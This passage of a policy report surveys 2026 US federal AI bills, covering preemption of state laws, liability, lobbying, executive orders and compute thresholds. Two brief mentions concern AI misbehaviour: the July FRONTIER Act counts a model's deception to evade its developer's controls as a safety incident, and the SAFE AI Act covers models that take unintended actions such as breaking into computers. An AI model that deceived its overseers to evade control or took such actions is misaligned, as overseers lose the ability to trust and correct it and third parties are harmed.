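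Trahan's office listed some state laws the draft would displace, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, part of another California law on marking AI-made content, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office described the safety laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, although Roll Call noted that the draft makes no such distinction.

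The three-year limit was meant to reduce what supporters of state laws would lose, but it also made the ceiling less useful to companies, which would have to prepare for the return of state rules. It did not win over the opponents, who included the AFL-CIO and the ACLU. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating." Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

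Part of the dispute was over how far the ban would reach. Development and use are hard to separate when a company complies with a rule about use by changing how it trains a model. If a state bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, a developer may argue that the law regulates development, and a court would have to decide.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it preempted so much state law. This judgment follows the calculation in the illustration, with a federal standard somewhat stronger than the states' and a high value placed on what states might do later.

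The sponsors rewrote the draft over seven weeks and introduced the main part in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its limit on state laws applied only to the subjects that the federal rules would cover: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes this limit as a ban on "new" state obligations but also as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The summary doesn't make clear how much of those laws would remain in force.

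The sponsors also brought the federal rules closer to the state ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a safety incident. The July bill counted such deception if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause. It backed the July bill after the sponsors preserved state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

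In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that was closer to the strong ceiling. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither chamber has passed a similar bill.

After the midterms, Trahan dropped the federal ceiling. Her November version sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may have stayed off because of the floor, but the election had also changed what each party could expect from waiting.

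### Three bills without a ceiling

By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

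| | FRONTIER Act (November version) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Models must meet federal safety standards |
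| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would let the Commerce Department's AI standards center limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a model could come sooner. State laws would remain the main detailed safety rules in the meantime, which makes the choice of a federal floor, a minimum that states can exceed, more important.

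Maloy's support shows that a Republican can accept a federal floor. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own," according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But she is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals.

The preemption dispute only partly explains why Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Dropping the federal ceiling on state rules did not lead to one. It removed one objection, but also the main thing that companies and many Republicans wanted from a federal law. Congress also passed no general AI law in 2023, when there were no state frontier safety laws to override.

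### Who could sue whom

Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm and who can sue the company. A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute themselves. Without one, enforcement depends on whether government lawyers choose to act. Companies fear that a private right of action would bring many lawsuits, including class actions, while its supporters doubt that attorneys general have the staff or political will to bring enough cases.

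| Proposal | Who could go to court | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Frontier developers |
| July FRONTIER Act | Injured people, in very limited cases | Licensed verification organizations |
| House Democrat's draft (October) | People harmed by AI, with an easier path to damages | AI developers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Third parties harmed by a model's unintended actions | Developers of the model |

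The July FRONTIER Act relied on federal and state attorneys general to enforce its duties. They could seek up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. A state attorney general would have to notify the federal one, who could join the case. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. This arrangement would avoid duplicate lawsuits, but it could also let a lenient administration take over a case and settle it for a small penalty.

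The bill preserved generally applicable state laws, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence or a defective product. Such a case may be hard to win if someone else misused the model, or if the model did something nobody intended.

The organizations that check the models would have much stronger protection. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Plaintiffs would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Few firms might take the work without some immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but this much immunity would leave a careless verifier at little risk of being held liable to victims.

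Other Democrats want to expand the right to sue. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers. The Senate's September draft included a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. How much that duty would help an injured person depends on whether the person can enforce it or only an agency can.

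Liability and preemption are hard to negotiate separately because most American injury law is state law. A broad federal ceiling on state law could take away lawsuits that people can bring now, while a new federal right to sue could expose companies to claims that no state currently allows. States have also found liability difficult. The Carnegie Endowment found that after the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, several state legislatures focused more on transparency and less on liability.

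### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Congress has tried twice to pass a general privacy law that would preempt state laws in exchange for a right to sue. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have overridden most state privacy laws and given individuals a limited right to sue after a two-year delay. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2. Both members who voted no were from California, which already had a strong privacy law.

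The bill never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement too weak. Most states had no general privacy law, so the bill would have given their residents strong new protections, but it also limited what states could require, and that limit looked too low for California.

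In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, agreed on a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It again combined preemption with a right to sue. This time House Republican leaders objected, partly to the right to sue, and the committee canceled its June markup just before it was due to start. By then, civil rights groups had also turned against the bill because a revised draft dropped its protections against discrimination.

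The precedent is relevant to AI because a compromise that satisfied its negotiators failed when it reached leaders who had not negotiated it, first Democrats protecting a state law and then Republicans opposed to lawsuits. A bipartisan AI bill that barred states from setting stricter rules would face both groups again.

The AI dispute resembles the privacy dispute less in substance. Privacy laws cover almost every business that handles personal data, so millions of people could have claims against thousands of companies. Many small lawsuits are less likely under the frontier bills, which cover only a handful of developers. A deal on the right to sue should therefore be easier to reach than it was for privacy. A deal on preemption may be harder, because a few large developers probably gain less from a single set of rules than thousands of ordinary businesses would. Privacy negotiators from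 both parties also agreed that companies needed new legal duties, while the leaders who would have to negotiate an AI law disagree about whether companies need them.

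## Industry lobbying, executive orders and the speed of the technology

Large sums are being spent to influence AI regulation, and some of that money supports regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, however, attributes Congress's hesitation to the fact that, in his words, "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." He was speaking to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, for its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

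### What the companies spend

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The figure probably overcounts some spending, because it includes fees from filings that list AI alongside other subjects, and the search terms covered robotics, smart glasses and self-driving cars. It probably also misses some, because it leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists and consultants who don't register.

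Some of the $130 million came from groups in conflict with AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbies against weakening copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

Companies report their total federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table combines first-quarter figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) with second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

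| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, which POGO calculated was 61% more than a year earlier.

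Much of this lobbying has little to do with a general AI law. In the first quarter, OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Anthropic's topics included military procurement, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Meta's included data privacy and children's online safety.

### The China argument

Lobbyists also need an argument that members of Congress can repeat in public, and the most common is that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. They argue that complying would take American companies time and money, Chinese companies would catch up, and China would gain the economic and military benefits of leading. President Trump made this case in September 2026, when he said that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI and data centers (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses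 new AI guardrails*).

In their 2023 Foreign Affairs essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding criticized the argument. They wrote that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that Chinese developers already faced strict rules from their own government. Chinese companies have since narrowed the gap, which weakens the first point. The second still matters because the argument assumes that only American companies would bear the cost of regulation.

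The argument that regulation would help China catch up also depends on what a law would require. Publishing a safety plan would take a frontier developer very little time, while waiting months for government approval could delay it significantly. People who make this argument don't always act on it. The Trump administration approved sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Bloomberg Government noted, although those chips would help Chinese developers catch up.

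Some industry leaders now reject the argument. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

### The super PACs

AI companies and their leaders also spend on elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give to candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and key individuals to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. Super PACs focused on AI spent much less, about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Part of the difference is the millions that Anthropic gave to a political nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money on elections.

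Two networks with opposing aims do most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Stan gives a slightly higher total for that race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and may not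 vote very differently from Bores on AI.

By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost.

These defeats are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because Republicans lost all over the country. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then had records favorable to AI. It is hard to tell whether those records hurt them without knowing how many of the Republicans who won had similar ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the first twelve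 competitive races called. Her count combines the two industries, and $64 million from crypto groups in Ohio made up most of the money on the losing side.

### Did lobbying stop a law?

Many AI companies wanted a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but they have failed to get one. Their most visible failure was the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium. The industry could still be strong enough to block a federal AI law, because a single committee chair can stop a bill.

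Changes in spending over time are a somewhat better test. Bloomberg Government put lobbying firms' AI income at almost $420 million since 2019 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023, which leaves about $120 million for 2019 through 2022, or $30 million a year. Spending in 2025 was more than four times that annual average, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in either period. Heavy lobbying can't have been necessary to prevent a law in the earlier years, when few members were trying to pass one, but it may have become necessary after ChatGPT's release, when demand for a law grew.

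The industry is also divided about what it wants. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have regulated frontier developers but let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The organizations evaluating models would not have needed a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

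Anthropic was therefore paying for campaigns in favor of regulation while proposing milder rules than many of its allies wanted. Such lobbying may not aim to stop a law, but it could still slow one down because legislators have to choose among competing industry proposals.

The November losses can't explain why the current Congress failed to act. Voters elected that Congress in 2024, before Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Fear of the group's money could have influenced members after the launch. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) similarly argues that crypto groups' power in Congress rests largely on fear.

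Spending figures are a poor measure of how much members of Congress fear industry attacks. If a member drops a bill because a super PAC might attack, the super PAC has no reason to spend anything. Donations to friendly candidates are also hard to interpret, because many of those candidates would have opposed regulation anyway. Disclosure forms don't show whether a meeting with a lobbyist changed a bill. The evidence is consistent with the industry making an already difficult law harder to pass, but it doesn't show that Congress would have passed one without the lobbying.

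### Government by executive order

An executive order can tell agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them, and it can change what the government buys. It can't create a new crime or a new right to sue, it can't override state law on its own, and a later president can revoke it in a day.

| Date | Action | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's order on AI | Developers of the largest models had to report training plans and safety test results |
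| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | The reporting requirement lost its basis |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump's first AI order of his second term | Agencies had to review measures taken under Biden's order and write a new AI plan |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order on state AI laws | A Justice Department task force to sue states; pressure on states through broadband funds |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on advanced models | A voluntary system for giving the government early access |
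| June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department export controls | Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1 |

Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies important to national defense. He could therefore impose the requirement without a new statute, but he would have needed one to make companies pass a safety test before releasing a model.

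Trump's order on state laws had a similar limit. His administration could sue states and threaten to withhold money, but only Congress or the courts could set the laws aside.

The June 2026 order asked developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, as Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* pointed out. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the framework for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

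The export controls on Anthropic soon made the system look less voluntary. Export law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and a company that sells a model over the internet has foreign users. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. In October, the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

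### Do orders make a statute less likely?

Some people argue that executive orders relieve the pressure on Congress to legislate. If the president is already dealing with AI, members can avoid a hard vote and still tell voters that the government is acting. Others reply that companies and safety advocates should both want a statute because orders are so easy to revoke.

The first argument fits late 2023, when Biden issued his order while the Senate was holding its AI Insight Forums. But Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law before the order either. If the second argument were right, demand for a statute should have risen after Trump revoked Biden's order. But in 2025 Congress spent most of its effort on AI trying to block state laws.

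By late June 2026, the administration's changes of direction had left some technology companies wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). More serious bills followed in the second half of the year, but a series of AI hacking incidents and an election in the same period probably explain them better than any shift in industry opinion.

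A president's incentives may matter more than either argument. Heath (2026) wrote in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. A statute would probably set criteria for blocking a model and let companies challenge a block in court. A president who can already make a company withdraw a model has little reason to accept those limits.

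Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that Trump rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days in September 2026. Trump also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that he considered his existing powers sufficient. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies asking for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse."

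On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Trump described it as only "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that it referred vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself. Members of Congress who opposed a law could now cite the accord as a voluntary alternative, and Trump might still veto any bill that passed.

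### Writing rules for a moving target

Even a president who wanted a statute would have to deal with a technology that changes while Congress writes the bill. The reporting threshold in Biden's order shows the problem. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. In 2023 the threshold was a reasonable way to identify the next generation of models, because more capable models generally needed more computation.

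Developers then learned to get more from each operation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A reporting rule that relied only on the 2023 threshold would have missed those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

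*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 with

10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

operations three years later, or about 1/216 as many. The calculation is rough, and a rule aimed only at the most capable models wouldn't have to lower its threshold that far, since developers also use more computation each year. But no legislature is likely to revise a number in a statute often enough to keep up.

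Congress wouldn't have to put a fixed number in a statute, though. Biden's threshold was a temporary default, and his order told the Commerce Department to define the covered models and update the definition. A statute could also let an agency revise the threshold, or it could base coverage on a company's revenue or a model's measured capabilities instead. Trump revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after it was signed, for political reasons, not because the number was out of date.

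Letting an agency update AI rules as the technology changes requires some trust in the agency. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so Congress would have to grant this power clearly. Many Republicans don't want a new AI regulator to have it. The speed of the technology makes it harder for Congress to avoid this existing disagreement about government power.

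### The European Union and the states

European legislators faced the same technology and passed a law anyway. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text. They added rules for general-purpose models, agreed on the law in December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but it lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it.

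The EU has had more trouble putting the law into effect. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready, and slow standard-writing contributed to the delay as much as fast technology did.

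American states have also managed to pass AI laws. California's frontier AI law uses the same training threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 computing operations, but it directs a state agency to recommend updates every year. Colorado, like the EU, postponed its law after passing it.

Rapid change in the technology didn't prevent legislators in the European Union, California or Colorado from passing broad AI laws, and these delays came after the laws had passed. But rapid change can make a broad law hard to apply and can give opponents a sincere reason to wait. Supporters of narrow bills can fairly cite the delays as a reason for Congress to be cautious about broad ones.
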